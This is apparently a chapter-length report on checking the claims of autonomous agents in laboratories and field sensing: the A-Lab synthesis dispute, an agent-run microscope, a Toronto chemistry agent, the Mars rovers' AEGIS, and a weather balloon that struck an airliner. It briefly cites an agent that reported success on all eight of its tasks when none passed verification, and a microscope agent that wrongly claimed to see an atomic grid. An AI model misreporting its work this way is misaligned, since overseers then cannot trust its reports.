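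Physical measurement gives slower feedback. Hathidara's live training used 2,880 runs (120 rounds of 24), which would take the town nearly eight years at one air survey each morning. The training also compared six attempts at each task, which the town couldn't do because it can't repeat a survey of the same morning's air. Zhang and colleagues trained their calibrator on as few as 100 to 400 runs, but 400 surveys would still take more than a year.

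Scientific work also often has no clear ground truth, as Kaddour and colleagues note. A programming benchmark, by contrast, comes with tests that a correct change must pass. An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for such tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. For the town, the nearest equivalent to a benchmark's tests is its random sample of reference measurements.

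Conditions the agent can't detect are a more basic obstacle. When damp causes a pollution reading of 58, the agent's reasoning, word probabilities and internal activity may all be the same as if the air were really that polluted. A calibrator that uses only these signals must then give the false report the same confidence as a true one, however much data it was trained on.

### What a confidence of 85 percent means

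Even a perfectly calibrated score describes a group of cases. It means that cases that looked similar to the agent, or to its calibrator, were right that often in the past. Suppose the agent's claims are right 95 percent of the time with a dry sensor and 45 percent of the time with a damp one, and the sensor is damp on one morning in five. (These numbers are invented.) If the agent can't detect the damp, its calibrated confidence is the same every morning:

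0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85

Over the year, 85 percent of the agent's claims are right, which matches its stated confidence, but on mornings when the sensor is damp, fewer than half are. If the sensor is damp on three mornings in five in November, only 65 percent of that month's claims are right, while the agent still states 85 percent confidence. The agent can cause a similar drop itself by choosing sites that are more difficult than those in its past cases.

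Ding and colleagues call calibration a "real but fragile" signal for verifying an agent's claims. They rank these signals in eight tiers, with formal proof at the top, software tests and physical experiments next, and a model's own opinion in the bottom group. On a damp morning, the officer would learn more from an independent humidity sensor than from any refinement of the confidence score, because the sensor measures the condition that distinguishes similar-looking cases.

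The town can still save some work by using a score with good discrimination to direct more of its reference measurements to doubtful reports. But if it sent the van only to those, it would never find the errors the agent makes with high confidence. The town can instead give low-confidence reports a higher chance of being checked, keep some chance of a check for every other report, and use the known chances to weight the results, as it did when correcting the agent's survey average.

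## Case reports from laboratories

Working laboratories run into faults that benchmark designers can't include because nobody has thought of them. Detailed reports describe how AI systems dealt with unexpected problems in a robotic chemistry laboratory in California, on a microscope in Boston and on a chemical analyzer in Toronto.

### The A-Lab and its 41 compounds

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to make inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets came from databases of compounds predicted by calculation to be stable. Software proposed recipes for each target, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and an X-ray instrument measured the product. If the target made up less than half of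 the product, the software tried another recipe.

The claim depends on how the software interpreted the X-ray readings. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each powder gives a pattern of peaks. Chemists identify a powder by comparing its pattern with those calculated for candidate structures. They then adjust the details of the best candidate until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. This step is called Rietveld refinement.

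The A-Lab automated both steps. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. The software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random. It took the most common answer and used the share of versions that gave it as the confidence. All 100 versions were trained on the same simulated patterns, so they could give the same wrong answer, especially when two structures have similar patterns.

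A separate program did the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns from samples of one compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and evaluated it on three mixtures of two other substances. In the A-Lab, it had to handle dozens of targets containing 33 elements in total. When its fit was poor, people did the analysis by hand, so not all the reported results came from the software alone.

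### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections within days. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he argued that some of the calculated patterns were completely different from the measured ones. Palgrave then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to re-examine the work in full. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked 36 of the claimed successes for four kinds of error. The 36 included two compounds that the A-Lab had made only with human help and excluded seven that made up less than half of their samples.

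| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one of these errors. Only one, the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none. Mineralogists described it as a new natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

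The most common error concerns how atoms are arranged. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, contains three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. In the predicted structure, the two metals occupy fixed positions in a regular pattern. But they can also mix at random in the same ratio, and chemists had studied that random version for decades.

In this case, the X-ray pattern can distinguish the two. The regular arrangement would add a peak near 21 degrees, and the A-Lab's sample had no such peak. The pattern also shows that the proportions were right. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.2140 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometer). In random mixtures, the width changes almost in proportion to the nickel content. The sample's width was 4.2031, so nickel's share of the metal atoms was

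(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

or very close to the intended quarter. The A-Lab had combined the right ingredients in the right amounts, but the result was a known material.

Other targets are harder to judge. In a compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that the regular and random arrangements have almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's pattern with a known random version and some tin oxide. They argue that anyone who claims a new material must check whether known compounds explain the data equally well. (This one is related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.)

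"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials, and that about two-thirds of its successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. The analysis relied on X-ray patterns reconstructed from published graphs rather than the original data, and the paper does not claim that its fits are definitive.

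### Identification and novelty

The critics had asked whether the powders contained the materials that the A-Lab's software reported, and whether anyone had made those materials before. The two questions need different evidence.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab's research group, replied in December 2023 with additional data. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim was to "show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". VentureBeat describes the new data as evidence that the products had the right ingredients. Having the right ingredients doesn't show that the atoms were in the predicted order, because the regular and random versions contain the same elements in the same proportions.

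The formal correction appeared in January 2026, according to Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They re-analyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this work after the original publication. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63 percent, compared with 71 percent in the original paper. (These are not the same 36 compounds that the critics examined.)

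The correction answers part of the criticism about identification. The team checked whether known compounds could explain each pattern, as the critics had said they should. In the 36 confirmed cases, they got a satisfactory fit only when they included the target. Their fits are better evidence than the critics' reconstructions because they used the original data, although they were judging their own laboratory.

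But the team counts a target as made if the product has the right composition and the same basic crystal structure, even if some of its atoms are in random positions. Mg₃NiO₄ meets that standard, though the A-Lab made it only after people reground and reheated the powder. The critics would count it as a failure because it lacks the predicted order. The correction doesn't establish that any of the 36 compounds has the predicted order, so the critics' most common objection could still be right.

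The team largely conceded the point about novelty, writing that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The corrected title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, replaces "novel" with "inorganic".

The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for 44 of the 57 targets. The A-Lab originally reported making 36 of those 44 without human help, but only 4 of the 13 targets for which the team found no earlier report. The numbers are small, and chemists may have left some materials unreported because they are hard to make. Still, the overall success rate mostly reflects materials that people already knew how to make, so it is a poor guide to how the A-Lab would do with unknown ones.

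The hand re-analysis used the same X-ray patterns as the software, so it could correct a bad fit but couldn't recover information missing from a pattern. The team called the four remaining compounds inconclusive because other known materials could account for their patterns. *Dara* (2025) describes later software that considers several explanations of a pattern instead of committing to one. Dairaghi reports that the A-Lab group's updated analysis also refers ambiguous results to a human expert.

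### A microscope tip that nobody can see

A scanning tunneling microscope holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current between them. The current changes steeply with distance, so a scan can show individual atoms. Image quality depends on the last few atoms of the tip, which the instrument can't measure. An unstable tip leaves streaks in the image, and a tip with two points makes every feature appear twice.

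Before measuring, physicists therefore reshape the tip, a process called tip conditioning that can take an expert hours. They send a voltage pulse through the tip or press it lightly into the surface, then scan again to check the result. Nobody can predict whether a given pulse or press will sharpen the tip or ruin it.

*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that operated a scanning tunneling microscope at Boston College. An operator first taught it the standard procedures and corrected its mistakes, and the agent kept notes for later runs. After every command that changed the instrument, the software returned fresh measurements to the agent.

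To measure the result, the researchers used a score they call BraggZ. The atoms of the sample, a crystal of iron and tellurium, form a regular square grid. A Fourier transform, which separates an image into repeating patterns, turns such a grid into four sharp peaks. BraggZ compares the peaks with the background around them:

BraggZ = (average height of the four peaks − typical background) / typical spread of the background

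If the peaks average 100 and the background is 20 with a spread of 4, the score is 20. There is no passing score, because it also depends on the scanned area and the rest of the image. A human expert inspected the images and decided whether each tip was ready, without relying on the agent's report.

In two runs, the agent finished with no help beyond its written instructions. Before the first run, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, the team deliberately damaged the tip. The agent conditioned the tip more gently than its teacher had shown it. It pulled back when a partial scan showed a bump rising toward the tip, and moved on when an area it expected to be clean turned out to be dirty. After 70.8 minutes, the BraggZ score had risen from 20.7 to 295.4.

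The other run used Claude Opus 5 and a different tip. The motor that moves the tip over long distances had jammed, and the instructions mentioned this. The agent made four short moves of 200 to 500 motor steps and checked the result of each. It also sent two identical voltage pulses through the tip. The first made the tip worse and the second sharpened it. After 116 minutes the run ended with a score of 79.5, and the expert accepted the tip.

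A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, received the same instructions but did not produce a usable tip. It also had information about the jam but, unlike the larger model, did not change its plan in response and ordered repeated moves of up to 3,000 steps.

### A bent tip, a dirty surface and a jammed motor

The researchers also tested the agent on problems they did not tell it about. They deliberately bent a tip and put it in the microscope. The agent reported that it could see the atomic grid, but the operator rejected the claim. The agent kept working and got a stable tip, but still could not see the grid. It noticed sudden jumps in current over a perfectly smooth area and suggested the tip had a second point. It tried every procedure it had, then stopped without suggesting the tip might be bent.

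The operator took over and also failed to get a full image of the grid within a reasonable time. The best score was 46.0. So this run doesn't show that a better agent would have succeeded, or even that the measurements contained enough information to identify the bend.

The team then fitted a straight tip, and a new run failed after 222 minutes. The agent had improved the tip but could not find a clean patch of surface. It recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which exposed a new region. The agent finished 29 minutes later, after one mild tip treatment. The tip had probably been nearly ready, with the dirty surface as the main obstacle. The agent couldn't have solved this itself, because the holder turns only by hand.

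The jammed motor caused a different mistake. Nobody told the agent when the motor first jammed. The agent noticed something was wrong and guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the glue holding it, so it ordered longer moves. Later it recognized that the number of steps it had commanded didn't show how far the tip had moved, but it did not identify the jam.

The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's voltage, which the team had blocked the agent from doing as a safety measure. The agent ordered three more moves of 2,000 steps each. The researchers later compared the positions of surface defects in images from before and after, and found that these 6,000 steps had moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometers, or roughly a thousandth of a nanometer per step, far less than the width of an atom. As with the power supply on the mirror-coating machine, the software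 had accepted commands that the hardware did not properly carry out. The agent still completed the task, and the expert accepted the final image.

### States that give the same readings

The jam and the bent tip were both hidden states. The images contained evidence of the jam, because the defects had barely moved, and an agent with better analysis could have detected it. The agent that ran the diamond sensor also had the data it needed when it missed a possible calibration error. The bent tip, however, may have left no evidence.

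Suppose that a bent tip and a tip with two points give the same readings, with the same random variation, whatever the agent does with its available controls. Any method of analysis must then treat the two cases alike, because it receives the same information in both. If it answers "bent" with probability r when the tip is bent, it also answers "bent" with probability r when the tip has two points. If those are the only two answers,

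chance of being right about a bent tip + chance of being right about a double tip = r + (1 − r) = 1

A method that recognizes 90 percent of bent tips would also mistake 90 percent of double tips for bent ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it is right half the time. Neither a more capable model nor a longer series of the same readings can improve on this.

Past experience can still help the agent choose the more likely answer. If only one in 20 such tips is bent, the agent should assume that the tip has two points, and it will be right 95 percent of the time. But it will miss every bent tip, and the readings will never reveal the mistake.

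A measurement that differs between the two states does help. Ordinary optical photographs showed the bend clearly, but the agent could not take one from inside the microscope. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents more diagnostic information, with extra sensors where needed. They add that a common software interface such as the Model Hardware Standard can only pass on measurements that an instrument makes.

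An agent can sometimes tell two states apart by taking a different action. The town's drone can't tell damp in its sensor from polluted air at a single junction, but it can detect the damp by flying beside the town's fixed recorder and comparing its reading with an independent one. A laboratory therefore needs to know whether any action open to the agent would produce different readings in the states that matter. If not, it needs another instrument or a person who can look.

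In the A-Lab's compound of lead, tin and antimony, regular and random arrangements of the atoms produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, so an expert with only the pattern would have almost as much difficulty telling them apart as the software. Someone would have to study the sample with a different technique.

### A chemical screening campaign in Toronto

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto let an agent choose measurements on a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates the substances in a sample and then measures the masses of their ions. Their instrument also recorded how much light each substance absorbed.

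The agent had to find the best way to turn the compound p-toluidine into the dye 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene. It proposed testing six oxidants or combinations, each at four doses, and experienced chemists reviewed the design. These 24 samples and four controls took up 28 wells on a plastic plate, which people prepared by hand. The agent then decided the order of measurement, interpreted the results and ranked the treatments.

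Before the campaign, a researcher approved the goal, the measurement method, the amount to inject, the wells that the agent could use and the maximum number of injections. Within these limits, the agent did not need permission for each measurement. During one stretch of 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, it submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main record of the campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

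| Reason | Requests refused or deferred |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Most of these refusals prevented wasted work or conflicts over the instrument. The best test of the limits on the agent's authority came when it tried to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled injection. After the refusal, the agent posted a request for the researcher to review. During the campaign, agents never requested an unapproved method, so the software's response to one was not tested, and the team did not test the emergency stop. Liu and colleagues note that the checks don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

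### How well the results held up

The campaign gave usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. The agent flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. Potassium permanganate produced the most dye, and the highest dose gave the best result.

Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye and found it consistent with the data. The team then made a pure sample of the dye, which gave the same signals in the instrument. This was the stronger check because it supplied new readings from a known substance instead of another opinion about the same readings. In the weakest samples, the agent found that the relative amounts of isotopes (lighter and heavier forms of the same element) didn't fit the dye alone. It attributed this to an impurity and reported the amounts of dye as upper limits.

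The agent's ranking of the treatments also matched one from a scripted analysis, and the instrument maker's software put permanganate far ahead too. Both comparisons reused the agent's measurements, so they tested its calculations but could not reveal an instrument fault or a mistake in preparing the plate.

The data didn't support a full ranking. As a percentage of the signal from the best permanganate well, the best results for the next three treatments were 8.2, 7.9 and 6.8. Each figure has a relative uncertainty of about 13 percent. If that is a standard uncertainty and the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference between 8.2 and 6.8 is

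√((0.13 × 8.2)² + (0.13 × 6.8)²) ≈ 1.4

which is as large as the difference itself. Liu and colleagues therefore don't rank these three against one another.

The 13 percent covers only the measurement and leaves out variation between repeats of the reaction. The team ran each reaction only once. The signals were 30, 78, 27 and 100 percent of the best result, in order of increasing permanganate dose. This uneven pattern could come from the chemistry or from accidental differences in preparation, and only repeat reactions could show which. Even the weakest permanganate well gave more than three times the signal of any other treatment, so the choice of permanganate is much better supported than the choice of dose.

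### A limit changed outside the approval process

The researcher approved a maximum of 20 injections. About 20 minutes later, the researcher asked for measurements of every well and raised the maximum to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new maximum went into the campaign's record without passing through the approval step.

This change did no harm. A person with authority wanted it, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But the agent's software enforces whatever number is in the record. If someone had entered 300 by mistake, the software would have accepted it, and a later report could still have stated correctly that the agent never exceeded its limit. To rely on such a statement, a reader also needs a record of who changed the limit, when and why.

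The limit also applied only to injections in the campaign. Twelve others, 11 of them made before the approval, did not count toward it.

### Replaying the campaign with fewer measurements

The researcher asked for every well to be measured, so the physical campaign couldn't show whether the agent was good at choosing wells. Liu and colleagues tested this afterwards with a simulated instrument that returned the stored data for any well the agent selected. They ran 23 simulated campaigns, with injection limits ranging from 1 to 28.

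The agent never found the best well with only one or two injections. With four, it succeeded in two of three campaigns, and with eight or more it succeeded in all 14. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. Testing the 28 wells in random order would take 14.5 injections on average to reach the best one.

When the agent had enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and didn't reach the best one until the 21st. This happened in a single campaign, but it suggests that the injection limit affected the agent's strategy as well as how many injections it used.

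Random order is an easy standard to beat. A simple rule based on the plate's clear structure, measuring the highest dose of each of the six treatments first, would have found the best well by the sixth injection at the latest. That rule is easy to choose with hindsight, and it would have failed if a lower dose had been best. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent with fixed schedules or standard optimization methods, so the replay doesn't show that an AI agent was the best tool for the job.

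All 14 successful campaigns with eight or more injections also used the same 28 sets of measurements. These campaigns are good evidence that the agent can repeat its success on this plate, but they count as only one case when judging how it would do on other plates.

### What a single case can establish

One well-documented failure or success is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. The Boston runs showed that an agent can fail to recognize a stuck motor even when it can see the images. An expert's confirmation that an agent conditioned a microscope tip without human help shows that agents can do this.

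Neither kind of case shows how often to expect the same result. The two unaided Boston successes came from trials that differed in the models, the tips and the condition of the motor. Even if the trials had been identical and independent, two successes out of two would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78 percent. The researchers bent the bent tip themselves, so it is not evidence of how common bent tips are. Researchers also choose which campaigns to write up, and readers seldom learn about the rest.

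A laboratory that wants to know how often an agent diagnoses a problem correctly can turn a case report into an experiment. It could prepare 30 bent tips and 30 straight ones, load them in random order, and hide the order from both the agent and the expert who judges the results. The straight tips would show whether the agent blames every problem on a bent tip.

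## Sensing agents in the field

The Curiosity rover on Mars has chosen some of its own measurements since 2016, a far longer period than any test or laboratory campaign described so far. Field records like Curiosity's cover years of wear, bad light and unfamiliar ground. But operators rarely have a second instrument at the same spot to check readings against, and most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the people who built or run them.

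### Rock targets on Mars

The Curiosity rover fires a laser that turns a speck of rock into glowing plasma, and a spectrometer identifies the elements in the rock from the light. Scientists on Earth normally choose the rock from the rover's pictures. After a drive, however, the rover can wait at a new place for hours before they receive pictures of it. The team could only leave that time unused or fire the laser without knowing what it would hit.

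JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rovers, developed software called AEGIS to use those hours. It works in four steps:

1. The rover takes a stereo picture of the ground with its navigation cameras.
2. An edge-finding program outlines the rocks in the picture.
3. AEGIS works out each rock's size, brightness, shape and distance, and discards any that it can't measure safely or well.
4. It ranks the rest against a profile that scientists set in advance, then points the instrument at the top choice or choices.

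AEGIS contains no language model and runs on a 133-megahertz processor. JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* describes a typical run from July 2016. Curiosity had just driven 13 meters, and the target profile specified bright bedrock instead of the darker loose stones nearby. The rover photographed the scene, picked a rock and used its laser on it in under 30 minutes.

The developers scored AEGIS by how often it targeted the kind of material the scientists preferred. They compared this with the rate they would expect from blind pointing.

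| Period on Curiosity | AEGIS | Blind pointing |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Over 93% | About 24% |
| First four years | Over 86% | Under 20% |

AEGIS directed the laser instrument 54 times in the first year, according to JPL's *Laser-Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*. If those were 54 independent trials with three misses, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 85 to 99 percent. Luck therefore can't explain the advantage over blind pointing. Both rates were lower over the longer period, perhaps because the rover crossed ground with less of the preferred rock.

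Blind pointing is the right comparison for the hours when nobody on Earth has seen the new site, but it is easy to beat. The scores don't show whether a geologist with the same picture would have picked a better rock, and they measure only the choice of target, not the accuracy of the reading.

The rover's aim can also be inaccurate. Its mast typically points to within about 2 milliradians, which is 1 centimeter at 5 meters and enough to miss a thin mineral vein. When people have chosen the target, a second mode of AEGIS analyzes a close-up picture from the instrument's own camera and corrects the aim before the laser fires.

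### Two layers of safety checks

The newer Perseverance rover has used AEGIS since 2022. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes how JPL engineers first tested the software in simulation and on a nearly complete copy of the rover on Earth. They then ran several tests on Mars, released a version with standard settings in May 2022, and let the team adjust the settings from February 2023.

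A badly chosen target could damage the rover, because the laser can pit titanium and pointing the instrument too close to the Sun can ruin it. AEGIS uses the actual positions of the arm and suspension to reject any target that would put part of the rover in the laser's path or point the instrument too close to the Sun. The rover's flight software then checks every command again and blocks unsafe ones, as command gates in laboratories do.

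A target can also become unsafe after AEGIS has approved it, for example if the arm swings into the laser's path. Just before the measurement, AEGIS checks whether the arm or the rover has moved since it chose the target, and cancels the measurement if either has.

AEGIS had selected 293 targets on Perseverance by May 2026, and none of its commands has triggered the flight software's protections. If conditions stay similar, the chance of a trigger is below about 1 percent per target, with 95 percent confidence. This is good evidence for the inner layer of checks but no evidence for the outer layer, because the flight software has never had to stop an AEGIS command.

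Francis and colleagues also report less successful runs. In a small minority of cases, AEGIS picked a light patch of soil between stones because the edge-finding program had outlined it as a rock. Sometimes it picked nothing. Once, the rover finished a drive on a slope with its camera tilted up toward the Sun. The software found very few targets in the glare and rejected them all because it couldn't estimate their distance reliably. The rover lost a measurement but didn't fire at a doubtful target. On later drives, the team pointed the camera away from the west.

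### Half the record from one profile

AEGIS now supplies a large share of the data. During one 2.44-kilometer drive over 83 Martian days, Perseverance's laser instrument measured 112 targets. AEGIS chose half of them, and people chose the rest. AEGIS chose every target in 12 of the 48 plans that the team sent to the rover.

AEGIS's default profile on Perseverance favors light-toned bedrock, so an average over the targets it selects would overstate how common such bedrock is, just as a survey that targets peaks gives a biased average. Reweighting to correct this would be difficult because AEGIS follows a fixed ranking, and a dark stone beside a large bright slab may have no chance of selection.

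This matters when the team uses the results to decide where to go. JPL reports one case in which measurements of AEGIS targets showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the scientists were looking for, so the rover drove on without spending time on a sample. That saved effort if the targets were typical of the site, but if they weren't, the rover may have left a good site, and the team will probably never find out.

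### A satellite that looks ahead

JPL has tried a similar idea in orbit, where clouds spoil many pictures of the ground. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* describes the first test of Dynamic Targeting, which lets a satellite decide where to look. The test used a small satellite called CogniSAT-6. According to Ubotica's *From Passive Observation to Live Earth Intelligence*, JPL wrote the application, and Ubotica operates the satellite with its builder, Open Cosmos.

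The satellite tilts forward and photographs the area it is about to cross. Software trained to recognize clouds analyzes the picture, and a planning program picks a cloud-free view. The satellite then tilts back and takes the final picture as it passes over. NASA puts the whole cycle at 60 to 90 seconds, during which the satellite moves at 7.5 kilometers a second. A person on the ground would have little chance to review the choice.

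NASA considers the cloud-avoidance ability proven. A final picture full of clouds shows that the software chose badly. But if the software mistakes snow for cloud and skips clear ground, the final picture is a clear view of somewhere else, and the error can't be seen in it. Only the look-ahead picture could reveal that error, so someone would need to keep it.

Mistakes that don't show in the final picture will be more serious in the next tests, which will search for storms and for heat from wildfires and volcanoes. A false alarm would again be obvious, but a missed fire would go unnoticed because the satellite would take an ordinary picture of somewhere else. To estimate how many fires the software misses, NASA would need an independent list of fires along the satellite's path, such as one from another satellite.

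### Two drives planned with a language model

In December 2025, a language model helped choose where the Perseverance rover would drive, but not what the rover would measure. Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover live, so human drivers normally plan waypoints and send them in advance. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), AI used orbital images and slope data to plan the waypoints for two drives, one of 210 meters on December 8 and one of 246 meters on December 10.

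The model, Anthropic's Claude, built the route from ten-meter segments, then critiqued and revised its plan. JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions along the route.

The engineers also reviewed the plans. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the plans needed only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. Sand can be a serious hazard for rovers, and Spirit never got out of a sand trap it drove into in 2009.

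JPL says Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude hadn't seen the ground-level pictures. If Anthropic is right, the drivers used those pictures to improve the plan, and Claude couldn't have made the same improvements by reviewing its own route because it had only the overhead view.

The successful drives therefore tested Claude, the simulation and the drivers together, along with Perseverance's own navigation system, which steers around obstacles between waypoints. JPL published a map of the planned and actual routes for the second drive, but even a perfect match wouldn't show what would have happened without the drivers' changes. Two drives are also too few to estimate a failure rate. The engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time, but that figure is a forecast.

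### A drone that disturbs the air it measures

On Earth, operators can place a reference instrument beside the agent's own in at least one spot. Reliford and Smith (2026), in *Toward a Closed-Loop Autonomous Sensing Framework for UAS-Based Particulate Matter Mapping*, did this for a drone that measures PM2.5, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust.

A drone's rotors stir the air that its sensor samples. Reliford and Smith's team simulated the airflow around a four-rotor drone and found a calmer zone about 20 centimeters above its body, so they mounted a particle counter there. The readings in flight still differed systematically from those of a stationary sensor.

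To correct for this, the team put a calibrated sensor of the same model 18 meters up, and a pilot hovered the drone at that height. They recorded the difference between the two sensors' readings and fitted a regression to predict it from the drone's own data, such as its speed, tilt, vertical movement, temperature and humidity. Subtracting the predicted difference from the drone's reading gives the corrected value.

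On held-out data, the best version explained up to about 53 percent of the variation in the difference between the sensors. The standard deviation remaining after correction is √(1 − 0.53), or about 69 percent, of the original. For example, a standard deviation of 6 micrograms per cubic meter would fall to about 4.1.

For now, the drone flies preset patterns, and the researchers make their maps afterwards. They plan to use the corrected readings to steer the drone toward pollution hotspots. This would take it away from the reference sensor and into conditions that the hover tests didn't cover.

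As an invented example, suppose the hover data include speeds of up to 0.5 meters per second, and the regression finds that each extra meter per second adds 2 micrograms to the reading, give or take 1. At 0.5 meters per second, the correction is 1 microgram, give or take 0.5. At a cruising speed of 5 meters per second, it is 10 micrograms, give or take 5. Even that range assumes the effect stays linear at higher speeds, which can't be tested with hover data.

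Wind is a second problem. Reliford and Smith expect it to affect the air entering the sensor, but they didn't measure it, and they flew in favorable weather. A correction fitted in light wind could be wrong in the gusts between tall buildings, and the user couldn't tell from the data. They name wind and vibration of the sensor's mount as likely reasons for the variation their regression can't explain, and they plan to account for both.

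The comparison also can't reveal errors that the two sensors share, such as those caused by humid air. The team had earlier compared three sensors of this model with a monitor that meets federal standards and found good agreement for PM2.5. That gives some reassurance about shared errors, but the sensors were stationary in those tests.

Where there is no reference sensor, the correction still produces numbers, but nobody can tell how wrong they are. The town in the running example could measure the remaining disagreement at the hover site and include it in the error band, but over the canal it could only assume that the disagreement was the same. Flying the drone past the lamp-post recorder can reveal a damp sensor. It would also partly test the correction, provided the drone flew at its normal speed and in that morning's wind.

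### The weather balloon that hit an airliner

WindBorne, an American company, runs weather balloons that steer themselves. A balloon can't push itself sideways, but winds blow in different directions at different heights. According to WindBorne's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the balloon drops ballast to rise or releases gas to sink until it reaches a wind that carries it toward its target. The company describes the flight system as AI-powered. Staff monitor the balloons around the clock and can intervene.

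On October 16, 2025, a United Airlines Boeing 737 with 112 people on board struck an object at about 36,000 feet near Moab, Utah. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the captain saw something on the horizon but had no time to mention it before it hit the windshield. Broken glass showered both pilots and cut the captain's arm. Cabin pressure held, and the plane landed safely in Salt Lake City.

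WindBorne had launched a balloon from Spokane, Washington, the previous morning. A notice to pilots about the launch operations expired that afternoon, more than 13 hours before the collision. The balloon's last reported altitude was 35,936 feet, and over the preceding hour it had varied between 35,800 and 36,200 feet. The airliner was at 36,002 feet, flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. It was moving at 395 knots over the ground while a 73-knot wind carried the balloon toward it, so they approached each other at roughly 240 meters per second.

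The NTSB made no finding about the steering software in its preliminary report and gave no cause for the accident. The investigation was still under way, so it is too early to say whether the software was at fault.

Four days after the collision, WindBorne wrote in *UA 1093* (2025) that it was still planning to use live flight data to steer balloons away from planes. The balloon therefore apparently had no automatic way to react to the airliner. The company's statements don't establish whether the software chose that height to reach a target or the balloon was floating there without being steered.

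WindBorne changed its software the same day to reduce the time that balloons spend between 30,000 and 40,000 feet, where most airliners cruise. By the end of the month, it had added aircraft positions to its flight planning, according to its *Hardware and Software Changes* (2025). WindBorne reported in *UA1093 Update* (2025) that time in that band had fallen by about half. Its system for detecting possible collisions was working by then, but the software for avoiding them was still in testing.

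It would take many launches without a collision to show that these changes worked. The company counts one collision in more than 4,000 launches. If the risk per launch hadn't changed, there would still be about a 37 percent chance of no collision in the next 4,000 launches, and about a 5 percent chance of none in the next 12,000. Launches are also a crude measure of risk, because a balloon can fly for weeks, and some balloons spend much longer than others at the altitudes where airliners fly.

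Near misses would provide evidence sooner than collisions because they should be much more common. WindBorne has its balloons' tracks and now receives aircraft positions, so it could count how often a balloon comes within, say, 5 kilometers of an aircraft at a similar height. Comparing that count before and after the software change would test the change directly. An outside body could repeat the comparison using the same records.

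### What operators don't record

The balloon's collision became public because it broke an airliner's windshield and investigators asked who had objects in the area. A wrong measurement rarely attracts that kind of attention. If AEGIS fires at an uninteresting rock or the particle drone reports a false hotspot, often only the operator can notice the error, and the operator decides whether to publish it.

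Operators understandably publicize their best results. JPL lists discoveries on rocks that AEGIS selected, including the highest chlorine concentration that Curiosity's laser instrument had ever measured. These discoveries show that the software can find valuable targets, but not how often it does, or what the scientists would have found by choosing targets themselves. Francis and colleagues report poor choices more openly than most operators, but they describe the soil targets only as a small minority and give no count.

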